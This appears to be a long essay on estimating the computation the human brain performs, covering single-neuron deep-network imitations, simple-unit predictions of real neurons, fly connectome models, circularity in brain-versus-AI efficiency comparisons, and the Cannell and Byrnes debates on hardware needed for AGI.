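The adding neuron can learn roughly one pattern per synapse. The branched neuron can learn more, learns faster, and did better on standard image-classification tests. Lauditi and colleagues trained both with a method adapted from machine learning, so the result shows what branched neurons could learn rather than what real ones do learn. The branches also add little arithmetic. A pyramidal cell has around 10,000 synapses on tens to hundreds of branches, and by the estimates above, 100 branches would again add about 11%.

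### The deep network that imitates one neuron

The best-known evidence for a much higher estimate of a neuron's computation is a 2021 study by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London. It is also the first chapter of Beniaguev's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*.

The team used an existing computer model of a large pyramidal neuron in layer 5 of a rat's cortex, rather than recording from living cells. The model solves thousands of equations to follow the voltage along the cell's branches. They sent random spikes to the model's 1,278 synaptic inputs and recorded its voltage and output spikes. Then they trained artificial networks to predict that output from the same inputs, millisecond by millisecond.

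Fully connected networks, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before, fit poorly even when deep and wide. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same filters to each successive stretch of time, fit well with seven layers of 128 units. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it assigned the higher spike probability to the one with the spike 99% of the time. It also explained 94.6% of the variation in the voltage at the cell body. Beniaguev reports that an accurate fit needs five to eight layers.

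The team also imitated a simpler integrate-and-fire neuron, which took a network with only one hidden unit, according to Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021). When they then removed the NMDA receptors from the detailed model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units could imitate it, *Functional Connectome* (2022) reports. These receptors are channels at excitatory synapses that pass much current only when the membrane around them is already excited, so the effect of one spike depends on activity at nearby synapses.

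Only the NMDA receptors changed in this comparison, so they must account for most of the difficulty. Beniaguev attributes the neuron's complexity to its ion channels and the shape of its dendrites, and to NMDA receptors in particular.

Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to run the seven-layer network. Each unit covers 35 time steps, so the first layer takes 1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiply-accumulates per millisecond. The other six take 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million. Rounded up, the total is about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron, more than a million times what the Izhikevich model needs. At that rate, the whole brain would need about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

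### Why the network's size is not the neuron's contribution

The size of the deep network needed to imitate a neuron shows how hard the neuron is to imitate with one kind of building block, to a chosen accuracy. It doesn't measure how much useful work the neuron does, so it doesn't support Nautilus's conclusion that, if neurons are like deep networks, the brain's computational capabilities are "much greater than we'd thought".

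One problem is that the network is only the smallest that the team found. They called their measure an upper bound and released their data so that others could look for smaller networks. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues found one in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023). Their model, which has slowly fading internal memories and two stages of non-linear processing, matched the same detailed neuron with fewer than 10,000 parameters, while the convolutional network had millions. If their model uses each parameter about once per millisecond, it needs roughly a thousandth of the convolutional network's arithmetic.

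The convolutional network is wasteful because its parts don't suit the job. Each of the 128 units in its first layer takes input from all 1,278 synapses, whereas in a real cell each synapse is on one branch. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) measured this kind of waste on an artificial problem. Three non-linear subunits whose inputs were grouped to suit the problem predicted the answer about as well as 40 generic units with random, fixed connections. The number of units needed therefore depends heavily on the kind of unit, although a better-trained generic network might need fewer than 40.

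The computation needed to simulate a neuron also depends on how researchers describe the cell. According to Nautilus, the seven-layer network runs about 2,000 times faster than the equations it approximates. Both describe the same cell, so the computation needed to run a description doesn't measure the neuron's own computation.

A neuron can't necessarily do everything that a model predicting it can do. As Carlsmith points out, predicting a hurricane may require a supercomputer, but the hurricane can't do everything the supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing neurons' abilities directly by teaching a neuron a task that a deep network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence that single neurons can do much more than simple models suggest. Paul Christiano, another adviser on the study, was very sceptical that a cortical neuron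 could do it.

The tests so far have been more modest. Beniaguev's thesis describes a first attempt to find synapse positions that would make the neuron compute "exclusive or", which means firing when exactly one of two inputs is active. *Functional Connectome* describes another study, in which researchers trained a detailed model of a layer 5 cell with the learning rule for a single artificial unit. The model performed about as well as the artificial unit. The cell might do more with a better learning rule, but this result is no evidence that it works like a seven-layer network.

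### Spike timing and noise

If the exact timing of spikes matters, a program has to update its neurons more often. Going from 10-millisecond steps to 1-millisecond steps multiplies the number of updates by ten. Some networks of integrate-and-fire neurons need steps of 0.001 milliseconds to reproduce how cells synchronise, which would multiply the number of updates by another thousand. But the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith typically uses 1-millisecond steps, and he has built simulations that recognise digits and predict sequences of them.

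Behaviour clearly depends on precise spike timing in some cases, such as when barn owls work out where a sound is coming from. In other cases, the number of spikes over a longer period seems to be enough. Some experimental brain-controlled prostheses, for example, use spike counts from windows of 20 or 100 milliseconds. In one large simulation, changing a single spike completely reorganised the network's firing within half a second. Real brains constantly cope with shifted and added spikes, which suggests that they don't rely on the exact time of every spike. Carlsmith guesses that spike rates are sufficient in many contexts but not all.

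Beniaguev puts more weight on timing. In the second chapter of his thesis, he added two features of real cells to an integrate-and-fire neuron: each incoming axon makes several contacts, and the dendrites delay and smooth the signals. With a simple learning rule, the neuron could learn to fire at precise times in response to particular patterns. So neurons could make use of precise timing, and a model that needs fairly little computation can reproduce that ability. We don't yet know whether most of the brain uses it.

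Much of the brain's noise comes from synapses. When a spike arrives, the chance that a release site releases its neurotransmitter can be below 10% or above 90%, depending on the synapse. A program can imitate this by drawing a random number from a simple distribution, which Carlsmith expects to take little compute. The brain can also make a synapse more reliable by giving it more release sites, so he suspects that much of the randomness is there to save resources. Most neural network models leave out this randomness. But Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist who builds detailed models of neurons, told him that the brain might control it in complicated ways, and that nobody knows whether a simple distribution would be enough.

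Noise also limits how much fine detail can matter. Anders Sandberg has argued that a brain whose function depended on microscopic details would behave erratically, because those details fluctuate constantly. Carlsmith found the general idea plausible but didn't know how to turn it into a number of FLOP/s.

### Changes in synaptic strength

Behaviour depends on learning, but many everyday tasks are over before the slower changes in synapses could have any effect. Someone who already knows how to tie their shoes can do it without growing new synapses. But the brain also learns new skills, so an estimate of the computation needed for all its abilities has to include learning.

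New synapses form too rarely to add much to a count of the brain's computation. In adult mice, only 3 to 5% of dendritic spines (the small bumps where many synapses sit) appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Short-term changes in synapses, which last from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, happen far more often and may help people hold things in mind.

A single number per synapse may also be too simple. If new experiences can easily change a synapse, they may overwrite old memories, but if they can't, the synapse won't learn. The neuroscientists Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed that each synapse has several linked variables that change at different speeds. This is a good example of evidence for extra detail, because the simpler model has a specific problem that the more complex one may solve. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that the more complex model needs 2 to 30 times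 as much computation as one with a single number per synapse. When another team added 30 such linked variables to each synapse of an artificial network, the program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

Matching the brain could take much more computation if the brain also learns by adjusting its ion channels, as the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith, because it has many more channels than synapses. Carlsmith says he can't rule this out, but he doesn't think ignorance about how the brain learns is a reason to expect the amount of computation to be large.

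### Chemical modulators and glia

Neurons also release chemicals called neuromodulators, which spread through the surrounding tissue and change how groups of cells behave. There is strong evidence that behaviour depends on them. They can change how a neuron responds to its inputs, and a circuit with the same wiring can produce very different output when they are present.

Neuromodulators probably add little to the operation count, because a program could use one slowly changing number for many cells. Neuropeptides, a large class of neuromodulators, are also released rarely. A nerve ending can take around 400 spikes to release a single packet, and an oxytocin neuron releases about one packet every few seconds. A typical cortical neuron, by contrast, causes hundreds or thousands of synaptic events per second.

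Glia seem more important than neuroscientists once thought. In zebrafish, glia called astrocytes keep track of how long the fish's actions have been failing and then trigger a change in behaviour. Astrocytes can detect activity at a single synapse, and some respond within about a tenth of a second, although many of their signals take seconds.

The brain has about as many glia as neurons. If each glial cell took as much computation as a neuron, the total would only about double, a small change in an estimate that spans several orders of magnitude. Glia also use only about 3% as much energy per cell as neurons, which suggests that neurons do most of the signalling. Counting cells could still understate the role of glia, mainly because a single human astrocyte, a type of glial cell, may influence two million synapses.

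A rarer feature, the direct electrical connections between some neurons, could require more computation. Eliasmith told Carlsmith that a program can model one as a synapse that updates at every time step. With 1-millisecond steps, that means 1,000 updates per second, compared with about one for an ordinary synapse. Even if electrical connections were a thousand times rarer, they would need about as many updates in total as ordinary synapses. Carlsmith still leaves them out of his total, mostly because neuroscientists treat their role as minor.

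### How well do simple units predict real neurons?

Beniaguev's team tested how closely a network could match a simulated neuron. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, tested how well the simplest kind of unit could predict real ones. For each neuron, he used the formula

probability of being active = σ(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

Each *x* is 1 if another recorded neuron is active and 0 if it is silent. The weight *w* sets how much that neuron counts, *b* sets how readily the predicted neuron fires, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. An active input adds the same amount to the total whatever the other inputs are doing, so the formula can't represent "exclusive or", where the effect of one input depends entirely on the other.

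Lynn then measured how much of the uncertainty about each neuron's activity the formula removed. The table gives the result for a typical neuron in each recording.

| Recording | Neurons recorded | Time window | Inputs used | Variability explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse hippocampus, running on a virtual track | 1,485 | 0.03 s | 214 | Over 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex, viewing natural images | 11,445 | 0.67 s | 108 | 91% |
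| *C. elegans*, moving freely | 128 | 0.59 s | 5 | 62% |
| Salamander retina | 160 | 0.02 s | 100 | About 30% |

The formula also predicted patterns that Lynn hadn't fitted it to. In the mouse hippocampus, it failed on only 0.15% of the correlations among three neurons. He attributes the low figure for the retina to input from light-sensitive cells that the electrodes didn't record.

These results support simple units, but they don't contradict Beniaguev's. The first three recordings used calcium imaging, which detects activity from a slow change in fluorescence. Even their shortest time window is over 30 times longer than the one-millisecond steps at which Beniaguev's network had to predict a neuron's output, so the recordings don't capture any fine pattern of spikes within a window.

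Predicting a neuron from its neighbours also doesn't reveal how that neuron works. Suppose two neurons receive the same inputs and perform the same complicated calculation on them. Each would predict the other perfectly with a single weight, so the formula would make both look simple. Lynn notes that his weights may reflect shared influences as well as real connections. He also found that the recorded neurons carry very similar information. Removing nearly 90% of a neuron's inputs from his models had little effect on how much the rest revealed about its activity.

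Dehghani replied to Lynn with an imaginary neuron that looks simpler when observed in less detail. It has two branches with three inputs each. It fires 6% of the time by default, and each branch adds 40 percentage points when all three of its inputs are active. If an observer sees all six inputs, direct effects account for only 55% of the information the inputs carry about firing. If the observer sees only the number of active inputs on each branch, and can't tell two from three, the share rises to 96%. If the observer sees only the average of the two branches, it is 100%. The neuron has not changed, but the average carries 85% less information about when it fires than the six inputs do.

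The example shows that a good fit with a simple unit doesn't prove that the neuron is simple, but it doesn't explain away Lynn's figures. Lynn measured how much of all the variability in a neuron's activity a simple unit accounts for, not just how much of the information that survives in the recording. By that measure, Dehghani's imaginary neuron falls from 14% to 4% as the view gets coarser, far below 90%, and Dehghani says he didn't intend it as a model of the recordings. Lynn's evidence therefore supports using simple units to predict which mouse neurons are active over a few hundredths of a second or longer. If activity controls behaviour at that level of detail, a program may not need to model how each cell produces it.

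### Predicting a fly's brain from its wiring

Models of the fruit fly are a stronger test, because they start from a map of the actual connections. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) used the wiring of 64 types of neuron in the fly's motion-detecting pathways and represented each cell as a simple unit. The map didn't give the strength of the connections or the properties of the cells, so the researchers estimated these by training the network to detect motion in videos. The activity of the simulated cells agreed with measurements from 26 studies of real flies.

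In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues modelled the fly's whole central brain with more than 125,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 50 million synapses. They built the model using only the wiring and the neurotransmitter each neuron releases. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones the fly needs in order to start feeding. They confirmed further predictions by using light to activate neurons in living flies.

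Neither model includes detailed dendrites, glia or slow chemical signals, so a wiring diagram and simple units can account for much of a fly's motion detection, feeding and grooming. It is less clear whether the same is true of other behaviours or larger brains. Neither model learns from experience as a fly does, and training may have adjusted the connection strengths in the motion model to make up for biology that its units lack. A fly's neurons also receive hundreds to thousands of inputs, compared with thousands to tens of thousands in a mouse or a person, so human dendrites have more room for complicated interactions.

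### Who has to prove what?

Because the evidence is so incomplete, the answer depends heavily on the starting assumption. Some researchers start with the simplest model and add a detail only when there is evidence that a task needs it. They point out that artificial networks do very complex things with very simple units, and that the choice of non-linear function often makes little difference. Christiano told Carlsmith that it is hard to think of any function for which the Hodgkin–Huxley model would be a useful building block because of some property that simpler models lack. Two other experts appealed to evolution, arguing that the first neurons probably did something very simple and that human neurons don't look very different from those of simple animals.

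Others would start from the full biology and require a reason for leaving out any detail. De Schutter told Carlsmith that many common simplifications have no solid scientific basis and are just "the way we do things". He thinks evolution works by adding complexity rather than by simplifying, and that researchers should study the brain's mechanisms first and use what they learn to decide what can be left out. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating *C. elegans*, warned that the success of simple models may be a selection effect, since people hear about the circuits where they worked. Carlsmith thinks a more innocent explanation may be that circuits near the senses and muscles are easier to understand because researchers can measure their inputs and outputs.

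Neuroscientists' models don't settle which details have to be counted, because researchers usually pick a model that is easy to run, fit to data and understand, whether or not it could do the brain's job. Many of the experts Carlsmith consulted said that opinions on this question, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling, their training, or wanting their own research to matter.

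The burden of proof should depend on the claim. Someone who says that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough has to defend leaving out each detail, because any of them could turn out to be essential. Showing that a computer needs at least 10²¹ FLOP/s requires showing that no simpler method would work, and a list of everything that happens inside a cell can't show that. Carlsmith's estimate is the first kind of claim, so De Schutter's demand is fair. But a program that does the task well would meet the demand even if nobody had justified the omissions in advance.

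### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether better recordings could settle the argument, using a system that engineers already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles, running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They had the complete wiring diagram and could record the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, far more than anyone can record from a brain. They then analysed the data with standard methods from neuroscience.

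One experiment removed each transistor in turn. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The rest affected some games but not others. A transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needed would perform some small operation that the other two games didn't use. It wouldn't be specific to that game, though a neuroscientist might call it a *Donkey Kong* transistor. The other methods also found real patterns in the data without revealing how the chip processes information.

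Some of these methods may work better on brains than on microprocessors, because a brain has no central clock or engineer's plan and usually copes with the loss of a single cell. Still, the experiment shows that complete data can be insufficient to determine which details matter, because that also requires knowing what the system is doing. Lappalainen and colleagues got so far with simple units partly because they knew that their circuit detects motion and could train a model to do the same. For most of the human cortex, nobody can yet specify the task that precisely.

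## When does the comparison become circular?

A comparison is circular when the standard for a system's efficiency comes from that same system. When nobody can specify the task, people tend to judge machines by how well they match the brain, and the brain by how much machinery would be needed to match it. Every measurement in such a comparison can be accurate even if both systems waste most of their computation.

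### What a ratio leaves open

Let *M* be the minimum amount of computation a digital computer needs for some task. If a program that imitates the brain does the task adequately with an amount of computation *S*, then *M* ≤ *S*. The imitation does not show how far below *S* the minimum is.

Suppose that a program needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to match the brain on the task, and that an existing AI system does it with 10¹⁶.

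| If the minimum is | The brain's method uses | The AI system uses | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | the minimum | 10 times the minimum | 10 |
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 100 times the minimum | 1,000 times the minimum | 10 |
| 10¹¹ FLOP/s | 10,000 times the minimum | 100,000 times the minimum | 10 |

The ratio is 10 in every row, whether nobody could improve on the brain's method (top row) or 99.99% of the brain's computation is unnecessary (bottom row). This is because the minimum cancels out: (10¹⁶ ÷ *M*) ÷ (10¹⁵ ÷ *M*) = 10.

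A ratio like this can still show that the system using more computation is wasteful. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for the task, the AI system could do it with a tenth of the computation it uses now. But the ratio can't show that the system using less is efficient.

In Carlsmith's bridge analogy, the number of bricks in the old bridge shows only how many are enough to span the river. If someone builds a second bridge with ten times as many bricks, the old one will look efficient, even if a good engineer could have spanned the river with a hundredth of the old bridge's bricks.

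Energy comparisons can also be circular. The brain has no FLOP count of its own, so people estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to imitate it and divide by the brain's 20 watts. At 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second and one FLOP per event, the result is 5 × 10¹² FLOPs per joule. At 100 FLOPs per event, it is 5 × 10¹⁴, so the brain seems a hundred times more efficient only because imitating it is assumed to take more computation.

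The effect can be much larger. The seven-layer network that imitates a single neuron implied about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, or 10²⁰ FLOPs per joule. Spieler and colleagues found a model of the same neuron that needs roughly a thousandth of the arithmetic. Using their model would cut the brain's score to 10¹⁷ FLOPs per joule without any change in the brain.

Lower bounds can mislead in a similar way. AI Impacts suggests reading its estimate of the brain's communication as a lower bound on what a computer needs to simulate the brain's connections and firing. A program that did the brain's tasks by another method might not need most of that communication, so the estimate does not set a minimum for the tasks themselves.

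### Four meanings of "equivalent"

People who ask how many FLOP/s are "equivalent" to the human brain could be asking for any of several numbers. Carlsmith sorts these into four groups and finds a problem with each.

| What the number could mean | The difficulty |
|---|---|
| The FLOP/s required to do the brain's tasks by any method | Example systems show what is enough, not what is required |
| The FLOP/s required to do them in a brain-like way | Someone has to say how brain-like, without choosing arbitrarily, and the rule has to pick out a single number |
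| The FLOP/s required by a system that people could actually find | It depends on what training and engineering are able to produce |
| A number based on some other analogy with engineered computers | It either turns into one of the first two meanings or raises new questions |

The comparison most easily becomes circular when it requires a brain-like method. If a program must reproduce every synaptic event, the number of events sets the minimum computation by definition, and no other method can use less. Without such a requirement, any method counts and the brain has no special status. A rule between these extremes could require the same connections, the same regions or only the same rough division of labour, and each would give a different minimum.

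The amount of computation needed for a system we could find isn't circular, but it changes over time, because a better training method would lower it without any change in the brain. Carlsmith isn't sure which meaning Moravec and Kurzweil had in mind, though he finds some support for the one that allows any method. That amount is hard to estimate from examples.

His own question avoids most of these problems, because he asks only for a sufficient number of FLOP/s. He also defines tasks by their inputs and outputs. Examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, and reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week, about as well as an average reviewer. Human reviewers set the standard of quality in the second task, which is harmless. The comparison becomes circular only when the brain also sets the standard for how much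 computation the task should take.

### The argument under Cannell's essay

In 2022, readers argued about this problem in the comments on Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency*. The essay concludes that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be with 10 watts of power, the same cooling constraints and about 10 billion moments of experience to learn from.

The commenter FeepingCreature objected that Cannell's essay seemed to judge the brain by how much computation existing hardware needs to emulate it. In the commenter's parody, Cannell asks "how much brain do you need to simulate one brain", answers "one brain", and concludes that the brain is perfectly efficient at being itself. Such a comparison would not show how much of the brain's computation is necessary for cognition, and brains and deep-learning systems could both be inefficient by orders of magnitude.

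Cannell replied that he had never used emulation in that way, and that a close emulation could take arbitrarily more computation than the brain. He had measured the brain against known physical limits and used GPUs, the graphics chips that run most AI, only as points of comparison. He thought the amount of computation needed for cognition depended on what "cognition" meant. He thought it unlikely that a conventional computer could do everything the brain does with several orders of magnitude less energy.

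His defence works for the main argument, because physical limits on energy are a standard independent of the brain. But one supporting step is circular. Cannell notes that a GPU performs about as many operations per second as current estimates attribute to the brain, and that the GPU is within one or two orders of magnitude of its physical limits. Since the brain uses 30 times less power, he infers that it must be near the limits too. This treats the estimated number of operations needed to imitate the brain as the brain's output. If each synaptic event did only a hundredth of the useful work he assumed, the GPU would be about three times more efficient than the brain.

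A limit on the energy per operation also can't show whether the operations were necessary. A pupil could add the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one, using as little energy per addition as physics allows, and still waste most of the energy, because the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same sum in three operations.

Another commenter pointed out that people and GPT-3 are both terrible at arithmetic compared with an ordinary processor, and asked how many other tasks are like that. Cannell replied that such tasks were just traditional computer science, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant "doing what the brain does very efficiently", not what computers were already good at.

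The reply was that this definition guarantees the conclusion. Computers first took over the work that brains were worst at, and the field of AI now covers only the tasks that computers can't easily do perfectly. If someone discovered an algorithm that did everything the brain does, but better and with a millionth of the computation, AGI would be impossible by Cannell's definition, because the brain would no longer do anything efficiently.

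Cannell thought that we probably don't live in that world and that anyone who disagreed had the burden of proof. His critic admitted to having little evidence that such an algorithm exists, but saw no significant evidence against it except that neither evolution nor people had found it. Pointing to a lack of known examples or evidence can't settle the matter. Showing that the brain is near the best possible requires an argument that covers every method, including undiscovered ones, and showing that a vastly better algorithm exists requires the algorithm itself. FeepingCreature had claimed only that the question was open, which requires neither.

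After the exchange, Cannell revised the essay to cover only the kinds of computation that brains tend to learn, meaning those that mattered in evolution. In two footnotes, Cannell accepts that the case for inefficiency is "quite strong" for newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers, and excludes the methods people learn for discovering physics or designing algorithms. The narrower claim is no longer true by definition, because someone could look for a more efficient way to do a task that mattered in evolution, such as seeing. But it leaves out much of the work that people want AI to do.

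### Emulating a calculator

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that estimates based on simulating neurons are probably too high. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he describes two ways of multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The laptop's processor can multiply them directly, which might take a few clock cycles. Or it can simulate, transistor by transistor, a pocket calculator's chip multiplying them. The simulation is orders of magnitude slower because it has to keep track of thousands of transistors, wires and capacitors, and nearly all of its work goes into reproducing the calculator rather than multiplying.

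In a 2025 update, he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, generally ran at about 3 million clock ticks per second. Programs that imitate it can aim for very different degrees of accuracy:

- In the 1990s, PCs running at 25 million ticks per second could play its games well enough, with patches for some games and small errors in the picture.
- A programmer who wanted a perfect imitation struggled to get it to run at full speed on a PC with 3 billion ticks per second.
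- Another program simulates every transistor in much older games. In 2011, the fastest computer available couldn't run it quickly enough to play *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed.

Measured by clock speed, the perfect imitation needed 120 times as much computing as the adequate one. The real gap was probably larger, because newer processors do more per clock cycle. But even the adequate program was copying a console. Rewriting a game directly for the PC might take less computing than the console itself used.

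The examples show why simulating a system usually takes more computation than doing its task, but not how much more for the brain. Someone who knows that a calculator multiplies can do the multiplication without simulating its transistors, but nobody has a comparable description of what the cortex does. Many estimates of the brain's FLOP/s already leave out most of the biology. Counting one FLOP per synaptic event is much less detailed than tracking every transistor in a chip, so doing the brain's task directly may save less computation than it does for a simulated chip.

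### Would one gaming PC be enough?

Byrnes used this argument to adjust Carlsmith's estimate. Carlsmith allows for 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second, but Byrnes thinks the top of that range is too high and uses 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. He suspects the estimate of 10¹⁵ synapses came partly from assuming all neurons have as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex, which have unusually many. He also counts only one FLOP per event, partly because he finds it plausible that dendrites in the cortex mostly combine their inputs with simple logical ANDs and ORs.

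The result is at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Byrnes would divide this by perhaps another 100, because running the brain's learning algorithms directly would take less computation than simulating the neurons that run them. He says that he gives no justification for that number. He leaves it out of his final figure, but it is one reason he calls 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper bound. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, can perform 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

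He gives a 75% probability that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run an AI as capable as John von Neumann at human speed, assuming about three years of improvements after it becomes widely known how to build such a system. He gives an 85% probability that a high-end gaming PC from 2033 could run the AI at a fifth of human speed or faster.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a human-level AI five years after its first demonstration, about 3,000 times Byrnes's upper bound. Byrnes wondered whether they were assuming no important new algorithms. He also noted that their test was much easier than matching von Neumann, so a very large version of existing models might pass it by brute force. If so, much of the disagreement is about which algorithms people will find, rather than how much computation intelligence needs.

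A PC also needs enough memory, and Byrnes used language models to estimate how much the brain stores. He guessed that about 10% of the cortex stores the sort of knowledge found in a 2022 language model, and that this knowledge would compress to 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10¹¹ bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes, which the graphics card could read 100 times a second.

In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books nearly word for word. The new limit is more than the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed, and the card could read 100 gigabytes only ten times a second. But Byrnes doubts that a person consults all of their memory for every thought, and he kept his original probabilities.

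His biggest worry is that researchers might miss a principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation, and make up for it with bigger computers. He also worries that his argument about memory is confused and that he should be counting synapses, which would put the figure at 10 to 100 terabytes. A less likely problem is that people might settle on a complicated algorithm when only a small part of it is needed.

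Cannell, who read a draft, objected that compressing the brain's memory might greatly increase the computation needed to use it. Byrnes answered with a rough comparison. One forward and backward pass of GPT-3, as in training, takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOPs. If the whole cortex runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of it does similar work, and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, then each thought takes about 3 × 10¹² FLOPs. GPT-3 would then need a tenth as many FLOPs for similar work, so the brain's bulky storage doesn't seem to save computation. But the factor of ten depends on the FLOP/s assumed for the cortex. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the two would be equal. Byrnes acknowledges that 10¹⁴ may be far too high, and a lower figure would strengthen his case for the gaming PC.

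### When the copy costs more

The large amount of resources needed to copy the brain can also lead to the opposite conclusion. *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (Chirimuuta, 2026) argues that human-like AGI is unlikely without dramatic breakthroughs in bioengineering or new kinds of computing hardware. Neuromorphic computing is the design of hardware that imitates features of the brain.

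Her central idea is practical medium independence, which a system has if some formal description accounts for its behaviour and engineers could feasibly run that description in a very different material. She argues that the brain lacks it because evolution favoured solutions that use few resources, and these exploit particular properties of living cells, such as the shapes of the proteins involved in chemical signalling. Reproducing these processes in silicon therefore takes far more resources. Engineers give up this kind of efficiency in general-purpose digital computers so that the same program can run on different hardware.

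Chirimuuta may well be right about how much computation it would take to copy the brain's processes, and that is a serious problem for engineers who want to reproduce the brain's combination of robustness, adaptability and low energy use by imitating it. But the computation needed to simulate a cell's chemistry in silicon would limit AGI only if no other method could do the same tasks with less. The Super Nintendo also relied on the particular behaviour of its chips, so imitating it perfectly took a fast PC, but PCs could run video games without that much computing power.

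She also cites a comparison between the brain's 17 watts and the 2 megawatts of a large computing cluster. The cluster uses about 120,000 times as much power, but it isn't doing the same task as the brain, so the ratio doesn't measure their relative efficiency.

### Did evolution and engineering find the same answer?

*Brain Efficiency* also offers an argument that doesn't depend on counting FLOPs. Artificial networks trained on natural images develop filters in their early layers that resemble those in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Networks trained under brain-like constraints have also developed two specialised processing streams, like those in the visual system. Meanwhile, deep learning has come to dominate AI. Cannell reasons that evolution and engineering are very different processes, so if both arrived at similar designs, those designs are probably efficient.

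Brains and deep-learning systems might share a design even if a much better one existed, either because engineers copied the brain or because both faced the same obstacles. The more likely this is, the weaker the evidence their similarity provides that the design is necessary.

There is a serious possibility that neural networks resemble the brain partly because researchers copied it. If so, the similarity is weak evidence that both designs are close to the best possible. Cannell raised this possibility himself in the comments, but added that researchers had tried many other approaches. That is a fair point, since neural networks had to beat those rivals. Byrnes then asked whether AI researchers would have invented neural networks by now without taking ideas from the brain. In his essay, Cannell describes deep learning as "brain reverse engineering" and says that some of the first successful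 programs for learning visual features began as models of V1.

The learned filters are better evidence than the general design because no engineer wrote them into the network. A mathematical theory called sparse coding explains why they represent natural images well. However, researchers chose the local pattern of connections that produces them, and the filters are only the first stage of recognising an object.

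The brain's slowness creates another problem for the argument. Byrnes imagined an image-processing method that needs far fewer operations but has to perform 1,000 steps one after another. By Cannell's figures, a step in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds, so the method would take 10 seconds. People recognise what they see in a tenth of a second to a second, so evolution could not have used the method. A processor running at a billion cycles per second could perform 1,000 simple steps in a millionth of a second.

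Byrnes used the sine function to show how a time limit changes the best method. A program that must calculate a sine in two clock ticks needs a giant table of stored answers. With ten ticks, it can first reduce the angle to its position within a single turn and use a much smaller table. With 200, it can calculate the answer using almost no stored data. The brain may similarly use large amounts of memory and tissue because it has time for only a few steps.

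GPUs don't have neurons' speed limit, but they also favour methods that do many multiplications at once. Cannell thinks there is a good physical reason for this. Fetching data from distant memory takes energy, and sequential work speeds up very little as chips get denser, so computers gain more by working in parallel. That explains why both brains and GPUs are parallel, but it doesn't rule out a method that needs far fewer operations. Byrnes suggested that an AI could run mostly on parallel hardware and use a small, fast sequential processor for the parts that benefit from it.

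Cannell also argued that evolution had come close to the optimum on so many other measures that its algorithms should be near-optimal too. Another commenter compared this with birds, which travel a long way per calorie, and planes, which are much faster because they can burn cheap fuel. The brain likewise evolved when food was scarce and cooling was difficult, whereas adding 200 watts to a computer costs very little. Even if evolution found nearly the best design under its own constraints, a different design could be better for a computer. Convergence is therefore modest evidence that neural networks are good among the methods people have tried, but little evidence about methods that neither evolution nor human research was likely to reach.

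### An efficient brain as an assumption

The belief that the brain is efficient also affects economic forecasts. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an estimate of the computation required to replace a worker on the hardest tasks. The estimate starts from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10²² FLOPs per year of continuous running. Epoch AI then raises this figure by one to two orders of magnitude, to 10²⁴, "since the brain is known to be highly efficient".

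The increase is hard to justify from Carlsmith's work. He estimates that a computer with the right program would need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to match the brain, so his figure already includes the translation from neurons to arithmetic. If it is correct, the minimum can't be higher than that, yet Epoch AI describes its larger number as the "minimum runtime compute cost".

A better reason for a higher number would be that the first systems able to do the work will use inefficient programs. That may be true, but it is a claim about the programs people will find, so the evidence would have to come from AI systems. Epoch AI calls the figure highly uncertain and allows for a factor of 100 in either direction, a range that includes Carlsmith's original value.

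The adjustment makes a large difference within the model. *GATE* assumes that about 10²⁸ FLOPs a year were available for running AI at the start of 2025. If suitable software had existed, that would have been enough for about 10,000 workers on the hardest tasks at the raised figure, or more than 300,000 at Carlsmith's.

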